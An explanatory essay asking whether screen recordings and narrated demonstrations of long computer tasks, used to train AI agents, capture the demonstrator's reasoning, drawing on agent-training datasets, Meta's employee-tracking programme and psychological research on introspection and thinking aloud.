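# Whether recorded human demonstrations of long tasks carry the reasoning behind them

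## What does a recording of a long task contain?

In machine learning, a demonstration is a record of a person carrying out a task, which developers keep so that a model can learn from it. Robotics laboratories have used demonstrations for decades. More recently, AI companies have started collecting them for agents, which are language models that operate a computer on their own by reading the screen, clicking and typing until the task is done. These tasks are often long, and someone who checks a contract or closes a month's books makes hundreds of small choices in an afternoon. A recording can capture every click, but it is much less clear that it captures the person's reasons for those choices.

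A person's decision process is whatever in them determined the recorded actions. It includes what they would have done if the facts had been different. Suppose one bookkeeper leaves a £300 error uncorrected because it is small, and another because she never saw it. Their decision processes differ, but the two recordings may look the same.

### An analyst and 240 actions

In an invented example, a lender asks an analyst to check the accounts of a furniture maker that wants a loan. Her computer records 240 actions, such as opening files, scrolling, searching, typing formulas and writing notes. At action 58 the ledger and the bank statement disagree by £310, and she scrolls on. At action 131 an invoice is in the wrong month, and she scrolls on again. At action 176 two versions of the stock figure differ by a fraction of one per cent, and she closes the file. At action 203 she stops at a payment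 to a director, opens three more documents and writes to the company with a query. Her report to the lender covers the director's payment but leaves out the small discrepancies, and she never says why she didn't pursue them.

There are many possible explanations. She may have a cut-off in mind, below which no difference could affect the loan. She may have taken the £310 for bank charges that the company enters a month late. She may know that the lender holds the factory as security and cares little about the stock. Or she may have missed something, since it was late in the day. All of these explanations fit the 240 actions. They predict different actions only in cases that never arose, such as a gap of £31,000, or a gap of £310 in a month without bank charges.

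### From the screen to training data

The recorder is a fairly simple program. The one in *OpenCUA* (2025), an open project on computer-using agents, runs in the background on the person's own machine and saves video of the screen, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree. This tree is a structured list of the buttons, menus and text on display, the kind screen-reading software relies on.

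These raw streams are too dense to train on easily, so software reduces them to a trajectory, a sequence of situations and the action the person took in each. *OpenCUA* treats pointer movement only as the lead-up to a click or drag, and keeps just its start and end positions. The software then pairs each action with a still frame from the video. If the frame came from the moment of a click, the pointer might already be on the right button, and a model could predict the click by finding the pointer. The frame therefore has to come from slightly earlier, before the pointer's position reveals the choice. The project's collection holds 22,625 tasks with an average of 18.6 steps, so the analyst's 240 actions would make a very long entry.

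This tidying makes sense if the aim is to teach clicking, but it also removes evidence of the person's reasoning. If the analyst's pointer moved down the column of bank charges before she scrolled past the £310, that would be decent evidence that she had seen the gap and had an explanation for it. A trajectory that keeps only the start and end of each movement omits this evidence, so she looks like someone who hadn't noticed the gap.

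Continuous video preserves more. For *CUA-Suite* (2026), experts designed tasks that they would perform at work, and the recorder kept about 55 hours of uncut screen footage at 30 frames a second. A viewer could use footage like that to check where the pointer was. But it wouldn't show where the analyst was looking, or include last week's phone call in which the lender told her about the factory.

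### With speech and without

A recording of a long task need not include speech. People can make a silent recording while doing their ordinary jobs, but viewers then have to guess their reasons. When people do speak, how much they reveal about their reasons depends a good deal on what they were trying to do by speaking.

In a think-aloud, people say their thoughts as they work, without explaining them. At action 58 the analyst might mutter "three hundred and ten, charges, fine" and move on. This speech is fragmentary, and a stranger may not follow it. *GUIDE* (2026) is a collection of 120 screen recordings of open-ended work in many kinds of software. Think-aloud speech covers 78% of its 67.5 hours, and the remaining hours, roughly fifteen, are silent. Its documentation describes the narration as "high-quality ground truth" for users' intentions and mental states. That is a strong assumption,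 and psychologists have argued for decades over how far people can report such things.

Explaining to an audience is a different activity, because the speaker has a listener to satisfy and so puts the steps in order, fills gaps and supplies reasons. The analyst might tell a trainee, "We don't chase differences of this size, because they can't affect the loan." That may be why she scrolled on, but it may also be what she tells every trainee, whatever she was thinking this time. Coaching sessions are the clearest case. *DigitalCoach* (2026) collects 72 sessions in which experts teach learners to use complex software, and counts 22,752 utterances, or more than 300 a session on average. A learner's questions can draw out things that an expert working alone would never mention, but they also steer the expert toward whatever is teachable.

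The last kind is the retrospective report, in which people describe their thinking after the task, with or without a replay to remind them. Watching the scroll at action 58, the analyst might say, "I must have taken it for bank charges." The words "must have" suggest that she may be inferring her reasoning from the replay, as any other viewer could, instead of remembering it. By then she also knows how the check ended. However, she could work in her usual way because nobody asked her to talk through the task as she did it.

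People in the industry tend to call all of this narration, which hides the difference between thinking aloud and explaining to an audience. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits specialists for AI laboratories, has advertised for recordings of work in Word, PowerPoint and Excel with "clear verbal narration explaining each step". Anyone who follows that instruction will be explaining their work to an audience, which a psychologist would not accept as a think-aloud. Workers must also set up the screen according to staging instructions before they record. Staging makes the data consistent, but an analyst working on staged accounts has no real lender to answer to, so some of what normally guides her may be missing.

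### How a model learns from it

The most direct use of a trajectory is behavioural cloning, which means training a model to predict the demonstrator's next action from the situation. The model receives situation 58, spreads its probability over the possible actions, and gets a correction that depends on how much it gave to the action the analyst took. Over the whole session, training adjusts the model so as to make this sum as large as possible:

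log p(a₁ | s₁) + log p(a₂ | s₂) + … + log p(a₂₄₀ | s₂₄₀)

Here sᵢ is the situation before action i, usually with some of the history before it, aᵢ is what the analyst did, and p is the model's probability for that action. If the model gives "scroll on" a probability of 0.9 at action 58, the term is about −0.11. If the probability is 0.1, the term is about −2.30, and training pushes the model strongly toward scrolling. The sum doesn't include the analyst's reasons, so a model that scrolls because the gap is small gets the same score on that step as one that is equally likely to scroll but never compared the two documents.

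Current agents generally write before they act. This text, called the chain of thought, lets a model work in stages. It can note the two totals, subtract, consider the difference, then click. If the demonstrations in the training data pair each action with a thought, the model learns to write similar thoughts before acting. The thoughts can come from the person's own speech, or another model can write them afterwards. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), for example, uses a model to write an "inner monologue" for people in existing screen recordings. Either way, the model being trained learns to predict the thoughts as additional text.

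Reinforcement learning does not need a recorded demonstration. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring ones more likely. To train an accounts-checking agent this way, a developer needs sets of accounts with known problems and a way to score the answers. Developers often combine the methods, using cloning first so that the early attempts have some chance of success. Reinforcement learning can then replace habits the model learned from people if other habits score better.

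### Who is recording

Scored tasks and demonstrations both take professional knowledge to make, and a market now supplies it. Doctors, lawyers and bankers write tasks for models and grade the answers. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) cites an October 2026 report by the CBS programme 60 Minutes that typical trainers earn between $20 and $200 an hour. It also cites Mercor's own figure of more than $2 million a day in payments, which covers far more than recordings. For recording work, Mercor's advertisement *Data Collection Specialist* offers $100 an hour, for at least 20 hours a week, to people who know programs such as Blender and GIMP.

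In January 2026, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors, through the training-data firm Handshake AI, to upload finished presentations and spreadsheets from earlier jobs with the confidential material removed. A finished spreadsheet contains even less than a silent recording, because it also leaves out the actions that produced it. At the opposite extreme, The Information has described AI researchers who record their own work, hoping that future models will learn to do their jobs. Some of them imagine giving an AI colleague the recordings of every meeting an organisation has held.

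The best-documented programme is Meta's. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) made it public on 21 April, drawing on memos to staff. Meta was installing a tool named the Model Capability Initiative on its US employees' computers. The tool would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional snapshots of the screen. In one memo, Meta told staff they could help the models improve "simply by doing their daily work". This is silent recording on a large scale, but it captures rather little, because between snapshots a log of clicks may not even show what the person was looking at.

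Much of the later coverage repeats a few original reports. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, relayed the Reuters story for Fortune on the same day and added a statement from Meta. The Verge reported that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had told an employee there was no way to opt out on a work laptop. In June, Meta began to let staff pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks, which also left gaps in the record. Later that month it stopped the programme, after some of the data was found to be accessible to other employees. WIRED first reported this in *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*, which included a statement from the company that it had no indication of improper access.

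The programme was still suspended in September, according to the latest account, a Business Insider report cited in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). More than 1,800 employees had signed a petition against it, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back.

It is unknown whether Meta ever trained a model on the data. Meta told Reuters in April that the data would be among the inputs, but according to Business Standard, the company has not explained what it did with it. Meta's statement about things like mouse movements doesn't settle the question, because Fortune quotes it as saying that its models "were using" them, while Reuters quotes the same sentence as being about what the models "need". So there is good evidence that companies want recordings and pay for them, but very little evidence of how the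 recordings have affected any commercial model.

Meta's stated purpose was also modest. The memo mentioned dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and a log of clicks may well be enough for those. In a separate memo, Bosworth described a bigger goal, agents that do most of the work while people direct and review them, and that "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". A log can show where someone intervened, but feeling the need to intervene is part of the decision process, and the log records that only if the person said or typed something about it.

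### Three questions inside one word

Saying that recordings like these transmit expertise to a model treats three questions as one, though they can have different answers.

A silent recording of the analyst's scroll at action 58 contains the scroll and the documents on her screen, but not her reason for scrolling. If she explained her actions aloud, the recording may also contain her reason, or one that sounds respectable but isn't the real one.

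A learner may be able to infer reasoning that is never stated in the recordings. One session does not settle how an analyst decides, but a thousand might show that she always stops at gaps above a certain sum, and a learner could then infer a cut-off she never mentioned. A learner can also miss reasoning that a recording does contain. Suppose the analyst remarks at action 12 that the lender holds the factory as security, which explains why she closes the stock file at action 176. If the software gives the model only the last few steps of history, the model no longer has the remark by action 176.

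Even if a model recovers the analyst's reasoning from her narration, it may not use that reasoning to decide. It might write "too small to matter" and scroll on, as she did, because it compared the gap with the size of the loan. Or it might scroll past any mismatch on a page laid out like that one, and write the phrase because the phrase usually comes next. To find out, one could change the £310 to £31,000, leave the rest of the page as it was, and see whether the model stops.

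## Can people report how they made a decision?

If the analyst says that she skipped the £310 because it was too small to matter, the recording includes her explanation, and a developer can train a model on it. The explanation may be wrong even if she believes it. Psychologists have been arguing since the 1970s about how often people are mistaken in this way.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson thought that people mostly guess at the causes of their decisions, much as a stranger would. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought that people can report the thoughts that pass through their attention, as long as researchers ask for those and little else. They were partly discussing different things, since Nisbett and Wilson studied explanations that people give afterwards, while Ericsson and Simon mainly defended thoughts spoken during a task. Recordings of work tend to contain both, sometimes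 in the same sentence.

### Stockings and detergents

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment presented as a consumer survey. Interviewers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that position might have had an effect when asked about it directly.

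In another experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then had to name, for example, a detergent. The pair "ocean-moon" brought the brand Tide to mind, as the experimenters expected. Across eight such pairs, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that these had probably had an effect, but their answers were a poor guide to the real influence. Nobody reported an influence for some words, and for another, more than twice as many students reported one as had probably been affected.

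Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for a reason look for a plausible cause rather than remembering how they decided. They judge what is plausible using theories about behaviour that they share with the people around them. For example, they would find sheerness a more plausible reason to like a pair of stockings than the pair's position on a table. On this account, people can still give the right reason, but only when the real cause is also one they would find plausible.

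If that is correct, strangers should be able to say what influenced a decision as well as the people who made it. Nisbett and a colleague, N. Bellows, tested this by asking women to read a job application. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had never seen the application guessed how such details would affect their ratings.

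For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured effects, and the observers' correlation was higher, at 0.98. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers' were about as poor.

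Nisbett and Wilson would count a report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it was more accurate than the guess of an observer with a general description of the situation. This standard also works well for training data. If any experienced accountant could infer an analyst's reason from the screen, the analyst's narration gives the developer little that another accountant couldn't.

Nisbett and Wilson thought professionals could sometimes be right about how they made a decision. In earlier studies, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could say, with some accuracy, how much weight they gave to each piece of evidence. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to training, since these people had learned explicit rules and could repeat them without introspection. The analyst has presumably learned rules about which discrepancies matter, and she could recite one correctly even if she had failed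 to see the £310.

### What passes through short-term memory

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that their studies couldn't show what would happen if someone interrupted people during a mental process and told them to pay attention to it. The think-aloud method comes fairly close to this, and Ericsson and Simon set out to defend it.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, begin with a simple model of memory. Short-term memory holds what a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items. Long-term memory holds vastly more, but a person must bring an item back into short-term memory before reporting it. Some of what passes through short-term memory is stored in long-term memory, which takes eight to ten seconds for each new item, and the rest is lost. People can therefore report what they are attending to now and part of what they attended to earlier. If something affected them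 without entering short-term memory, they have no memory of it and can only infer it.

*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives the example of someone multiplying 24 by 36 while thinking aloud. The person says things like "carry the 2", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". A researcher can identify the method from these fragments without relying on the speaker's account of how the mind works, because 144 is 24 × 6 and 720 is 24 × 30. Somebody who had multiplied 25 by 36 and then subtracted 36 would have said "nine hundred" along the way.

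Ericsson and Simon sort such speech into three levels:

1. At Level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words, such as "one forty four".
2. At Level 2, they first have to put a thought into words, for example when they are picturing a shape. This may slow them down, but on the theory it leaves the order of their thoughts alone.
3. At Level 3, they do something more with the thought before speaking. They may pick out only thoughts of a certain kind, or work out a reason for what they are doing.

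Level 3 narration can make people consider information they would not otherwise have considered, so it may change how they do the task. Mercor asks for Level 3 narration when it requests an explanation of each step. The analyst who mutters "three hundred and ten, charges, fine" is at Level 1 or 2.

A Level 1 report can be accurate and still leave out most of the decision. The theory gives three reasons. First, some information never enters short-term memory. People recognise a familiar face or word within about a tenth of a second and are aware only of the result, so the analyst may know that the gap looks like bank charges without knowing what made it look that way. Second, people don't say everything they are attending to, and they tend to go quiet when the work gets hard, which makes difficult decisions harder to record. Third, people who report afterwards can no longer retrieve some of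 their thoughts. Ericsson and Simon therefore follow the psychologist Karl Duncker, who advised relying on what a transcript contains and concluding little from what it omits.

How an interviewer asks also matters. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether somebody solved a puzzle by working toward an intermediate goal. A "yes" to the question "Did you use this goal?" is weak evidence, because people can say yes without remembering anything. It is stronger evidence if they name the goal when asked whether they had any, and stronger still if they mention it unprompted while describing what they did.

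### Why the two sides read the same evidence differently

In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier ran an experiment that both sides discuss. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to reach both at once, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also gave some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless one.

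To Nisbett and Wilson, this suggests that even the people who correctly named the hint may only have been naming something plausible. Ericsson and Simon point out that the people who missed the hint described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who remembered more than one step also remembered the hint. We would expect this if some of them had a series of thoughts to recall and others didn't. The useless hint is still a problem for their view, though, because it shows that people will fill a gap in memory with a plausible explanation without noticing.

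Ericsson and Simon thought that most of the 1977 evidence involved questions that people could not answer from memory. In one experiment, an interviewer told people that they had accepted stronger electric shocks than most and asked them why. They had no memory of being above average, so they were likely to speculate. In many of the experiments, each person saw only one version of the materials, so nobody experienced the difference between groups that the researchers measured.

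Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made related objections in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978). They argued that Nisbett and Wilson's claim was hard to refute because they had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also objected to the statistics, and their reanalysis of the job-application study found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own processes. The correlations in that study look fragile. Each one compares averages for only five details, and a correlation of −0.31 from five points is compatible, by the usual calculation, with true values from about −0.94 to 0.79. Smith and Miller wanted researchers to ask when people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they do. The psychologist Peter White later also criticised the division between mental contents, which people can supposedly report, and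 mental processes, which they supposedly can't.

Another critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), called the 1977 review of earlier research selective and blamed some of the results on demand characteristics, which are cues about what an experimenter expects or will find sensible. Such cues may have affected the stockings study. Some shoppers may have suspected that position had swayed them but denied it to avoid looking foolish, a possibility Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. The critique also argued that agreement between participants and observers is ambiguous, because both may be guessing, or one may know the answer and the other may have guessed well.

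These objections weaken the claim that people have no access to their decisions, but they don't explain away the stockings result. The shoppers may have thought "this one feels better made", and they may have thought so because they came to that pair last. If so, they reported the thought accurately but couldn't report its cause. Ericsson and Simon can accept this result, but it should concern a developer hoping to record decision processes, because position was part of what determined the choice.

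### Explaining a choice they had not made

The best-known later evidence against self-knowledge comes from a 2005 study in which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People caught no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed one, they generally explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature, such as earrings, that the woman they had actually chosen did not have. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

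An explanation like that can't be a memory of why the person chose the first face, so it must come from the photograph in their hand, general ideas about attractiveness, or both. The experiment shows that people can give a fluent, sincere explanation that doesn't come from any memory of the decision. A retrospective report with a replay carries some of the same risk, because the analyst can take reasons from what she sees on the screen instead of remembering them.

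This doesn't prove that people's explanations of their real choices come about in the same way. Choosing between two strangers' faces also gives people little at stake and few reasons to remember. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on interpreting AI models, reviews this literature and notes that misleading feedback influenced people more when their internal evidence was weak. People could still be highly confident in incorrect reports, so confidence is a poor guide to which reports to keep.

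In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people describe in detail how they had made the choice. People detected 80% of the swaps for those choices, a large improvement that fits Ericsson and Simon's advice to ask about specific episodes. However, detecting a swap only requires remembering which face one chose. The interview may have improved people's memory of the face without improving their knowledge of why they liked it.

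### Stated weights against actual choices

To check the reason someone gives for a decision, researchers need an independent estimate of what drove it. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, got one by having each participant, all in the United States, make 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby, and the experimenters varied these from one choice to the next. Afterwards, participants stated how much weight they had given to each attribute.

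The simplest model of such a choice gives each home a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉, where each x is the home's value on an attribute and each w is how much the person cares about that attribute. The person is more likely to choose the home with the higher score. Given 100 of a person's choices, a computer can search for the weights that best reproduce them. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of shortcuts, such as looking at only one attribute. The full weighing model best described only 40% of participants, whereas older studies had assumed that everyone used it.

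For the average participant, the correlation between the weights they stated and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies with homes, and 0.57 in the one with films. About half the people choosing homes had an easier task because they relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Excluding these people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at reporting which shortcuts they had taken. Between 35% and 47% described their method completely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

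Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed observers all the choices a participant had made and paid them more for more accurate estimates of the participant's weights. The participants, who were not paid for accuracy, still did better, with average correlations higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The observers had seen the same choices and presumably shared the same general theories, so the participants seem to have known something that was not visible in their behaviour. Participants' private theories about themselves might explain some of the gap, but observers who were demographically similar to the participant did no better than others.

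The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their predictions averaged 0.44, and senior academics were furthest off, at 0.32.

This is the best evidence here that people know a lot about their own decisions, but the conditions were favourable. The relevant attributes were listed on the screen, and the experimenters told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The experimenters did not ask whether a home had an advantage because it appeared on the right, so a person could do very well in this study and still be wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings in the stockings study. People also had to summarise 100 similar choices, which is easier in some ways than explaining a single one.

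*Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* analyses an experiment with a less favourable result. People rated foods and also chose between pairs of them, and they picked the food they had rated higher only 64% of the time. That could be noise in recalling how much they liked each food, but the paper proposes that people work out a food's value afresh during each decision, and that the result depends partly on the other option. If the paper is right, a sincere rating may describe fairly well how someone valued a food when rating it, but be a poor guide to how they valued it when choosing.

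### Thinking aloud at scale

Think-aloud studies often used to have only a handful of participants, because researchers had to transcribe and code everything by hand. Speech recognition and language models now do much of that work. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 640 people to think aloud while solving ten problems each in the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the sets of numbers the player had considered and the operations that led from one to the next.

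Human coders took 8 hours and 15 minutes on average to code 50 attempts. The model coded nearly 5,000 in under two hours, for $74. Its graphs matched the human coders' graphs less closely than two human coders' graphs matched each other, but they usually looked sensible.

The graphs contain information that the final answers don't. Players succeeded 20% of the time on problems that require division, against 59% on the rest. The answers alone would show that gap, but the speech suggests a reason for it, since 47% of those who failed the division problems had never tried division as far as the transcripts showed. Players also did better when they set one intermediate goal, such as making 4 and 6, than when they set none, though this pattern was weaker or absent when other language models did the coding.

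This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a player may think of division, reject it and say nothing. Players also often fell silent. An automatic detector told them to speak up whenever they went quiet for 20 seconds, but Wurgaft and colleagues still discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts because the transcripts held nothing relevant to the game. After all exclusions, 541 of the 640 people remained. The coding also lost some useful remarks. A player who said that there had to be some multiplication somewhere was plainly reasoning about the problem, but the graphs could not represent a thought that general.

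Arithmetic is also where Ericsson and Simon's theory should work best, because people do the steps slowly, in words, and attend to them one at a time. An analyst subtracting two totals is doing something similar, but one who feels that a director's payment looks wrong may not be.

### Does better prediction make a report true?

Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used speech to help model people's choices. Their 72 participants each made 19 choices between gambles while thinking aloud. A language model then wrote small programs to reproduce each person's choices, trying to improve on its best attempt so far. Its prompt contained only choices in one condition and also included the person's words in the other. The researchers kept ten of the 19 choices out of the prompt and used them to score the programs.

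The score was the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable quantities in the program, n is the number of choices, and L is the probability the program gives to the person's actual choices. A lower score is better. A program with two adjustable quantities that gives each of ten choices a probability of 0.7 scores about 11.7. A program with three that gives each choice a probability of 0.8 scores about 11.4, because the penalty for the third quantity offsets most of the improvement in fit.

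Adding the think-aloud improved the score for 59.7% of participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant. Xie and colleagues sorted the programs into three main families. Some programs calculated a value for each gamble and compared the two values directly, others first transformed and combined the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble, and a third group applied if-then rules. For 69.4% of participants, the best program with the think-aloud belonged to a different family from the best program without it.

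The second figure, 69.4%, can't establish on its own that the changes reflect something real, though they may well do so. Xie and colleagues don't report how often rerunning the search on the same choices changed the family. If the search had picked at random among three equally common families, about 67% of participants would have changed family anyway.

The improvement in prediction is better evidence, though the ten reserved choices weren't a completely fresh test, because the search also used them to select its best program in both conditions. At the least, the improvement suggests that people's words carried information about their other choices that the program-writing model hadn't found in the choices it was given. It was given only nine per person, and many different programs will reproduce nine choices.

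What people say about a decision can help predict their choices without describing what caused the decision. Suppose a participant says, "I'm a cautious person, so I'll take the safe one." A program that treats this person as cautious will probably predict their choice in the next gamble better. But the remark might reflect a self-image that goes along with cautious choices, while the choices come from something simpler, such as avoiding any option with a zero in it. A person's age might also improve the predictions, even though it isn't a report of their thinking.

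Nisbett and Wilson's comparison would help here. Researchers could give the program-writing model the words of a different person who had made the same choices, or an explanation by an observer who had seen only the choices. If those worked as well as the participant's own words, the benefit would come from sensible talk about gambles in general. If the participant's own words worked better, they would at least contain information specific to that participant. To show that this information was the reason for the choice, researchers would still have to change the feature the participant mentioned and see whether the choice changed.

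A report may also be true of one decision but useless for predicting the next. For example, the analyst may truthfully say that she skipped a page because she had checked it that morning.

### Which of the analyst's reports to believe

When the analyst checks accounts, her most trustworthy reports are of calculations and comparisons she says aloud as she makes them. If she mutters "three hundred and ten" at action 58, she has almost certainly read both totals and subtracted one from the other. This rules out the possibility that she never saw the difference between the totals, which the silent recording could not do.

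People should also be able to report fairly well how they made a deliberate choice between a few options. Suppose she has time to chase only one of two missing invoices, and weighs their size against how long each will take. This resembles choosing a home to rent, and she can probably say what mattered most, especially if someone asks her straight away. Nisbett and Wilson thought delay was perhaps the main cause of inaccurate reports, and Ericsson and Simon also wanted researchers to ask at once, so an interview at the end of the day would be a poor substitute.

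When she cites a rule of her profession, she is likely to be right about how she generally works, but her explanation is weaker evidence of how she made a decision about a particular scroll.

Her sense that the director's payment looks odd is harder to interpret. She can report that the payment caught her eye, and when. If she then says what was odd about it, she may be remembering what she noticed or examining the payment now and finding something odd, and she might not be able to tell which. Practice makes the two harder to distinguish if it turns slow, deliberate steps into quick recognition.

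People's reports of how they made a decision are least reliable when the cause is something nobody would think of as a reason. Someone reviewing a company's files might be influenced by the order in which she opened them, or by seeing an unusually large error just before a small one. People also easily overlook the influence of things that didn't happen. She may distrust the company partly because it never sent a routine document, but explain her distrust by pointing to something it did send.

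A decision process includes what she would have done if the facts had been different, which is especially hard for her to report. If an interviewer asks whether she would have stopped at a gap of £3,000, then according to Ericsson and Simon's theory she has no memory to consult, because no such gap came up, so she has to predict her own behaviour. The people who rented imaginary homes could do something like this, since the weights they stated implied what would have changed their minds, but they had just made 100 choices with varying facts. Without that experience, people can predict their behaviour or reactions wrongly. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, people read part of a novel with a vivid passage removed and said the passage would have made the story more moving, but it had no detectable effect on the people who did read it.

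## Does speaking during the work change the work?

Even if everything the analyst says about her work is true, saying it may change how she works. Psychologists call this reactivity. The recording still accurately shows what she did that afternoon, but she was talking as she checked the accounts, and a developer may want an agent to learn how she checks them when she isn't.

Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that thinking aloud will only slow people down, while explaining will change how they think.

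### Ninety-four studies

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, tested the prediction by combining 94 studies, which had nearly 3,500 participants in total. Each study compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently.

The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On a test scaled like an IQ test, that is a loss of about one point. *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) reports that this result comes from 47 studies with up to 1,995 people. People who thought aloud did take longer.

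In another 27 studies, with up to 875 people, participants had to explain what they were doing, and on average they did better than silent participants. Hertzum and Holmegaard report that explaining accounted for 24% of the variation in performance, which would be a large effect. If 0.24 is a correlation, like the −0.03, explaining accounted for only about 6% of the variation, or roughly seven points on the same test.

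So the prediction held up well, and a developer might welcome the second result. If the aim is an agent that checks accounts well, recording the analyst when she works better than usual does no harm. The change is more of a problem if the developer wants to know why she normally skips a £310 gap, because having to explain herself may lead her to investigate it.

### What an average near zero can hide

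Speaking could help some people and hurt others while the average effect stayed near zero. In 2010, Mark Fox and Neil Charness found that thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about abstract patterns, by the equivalent of 11 IQ points. Younger adults didn't benefit, and thinking aloud had no effect on three other tasks. Double and Birney (2019) write in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* that the reason is still unclear. Fox and Charness suspected that speaking helps older people ignore irrelevant information, but they found no evidence for it.

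Double and Birney studied a different kind of report, asking people to rate their confidence after each problem. Giving the ratings improved the scores of people who were confident in their reasoning and lowered the scores of people who weren't, even after adjusting for ability.

Accuracy is also a crude measure of whether someone's thinking has changed. Suppose the analyst normally scans a ledger for payments that look odd, but goes through it line by line when speaking. She might find the same number of problems either way. This would count as no effect in the meta-analysis, but a model trained on her actions would learn a different method.

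Hertzum and Holmegaard's own experiment is somewhat reassuring. They had 32 people, half of them thinking aloud, play a game like Mastermind, in which players have up to eight guesses to work out a four-digit code. The two groups solved similar shares of the codes and used similar numbers of guesses. The time they spent on each guess and the share of possible codes it ruled out also changed in much the same way from the first guess to the eighth. With only 16 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed fairly large differences.

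### Graphs, puzzles and faces

Some researchers have found that plain thinking aloud does interfere. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, gave 60 psychology students at the University of Huddersfield six line graphs each. One graph showed how maize yield depended on nitrogen and on how densely the plants grew. There were four groups of 15:

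- One group thought aloud with the experimenter present.
- Another thought aloud alone.
- A third thought aloud and then summarised what they had understood.
- The last studied each graph silently for as long as they liked before saying what they had understood.

The silent group interpreted the most graphs correctly. Ali and Peebles ranked all 60 students, giving higher ranks to better scores. The silent group's average rank was 40.8, compared with 24.6, 27.0 and 29.6 for the other three groups. The difference between the silent group and the ordinary think-aloud group was statistically significant (p = 0.005).

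Part of this difference may come from the scoring. An incorrect interpretation counted against a student unless a correct one followed it. A silent student could drop a wrong idea unnoticed, while a student thinking aloud had to correct it aloud. The students who gave a summary had a chance to correct their earlier mistakes, which makes them the fairest comparison with the silent group. They still ranked 11 places lower than the silent group on average, but the reported tests appear to compare each group only with the ordinary think-aloud group, so it is hard to say how reliable that gap is.

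Ali and Peebles suggest that speaking competes with the task for limited mental resources. If so, narration would interfere most with the hardest parts of the analyst's work, which are probably the parts a developer most wants to record.

Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, tested whether talking interferes with insight problems, puzzles on which people get stuck and then tend to see the answer suddenly. They interrupted people working on such problems. Those who had to describe their strategies during the interruption went on to solve fewer problems than those who did something unrelated. In a later experiment, thinking aloud also hurt performance on insight problems, but not on problems that people can solve step by step. The researchers took this to mean that insight depends on processes that people can't put into words and that talking disrupts.

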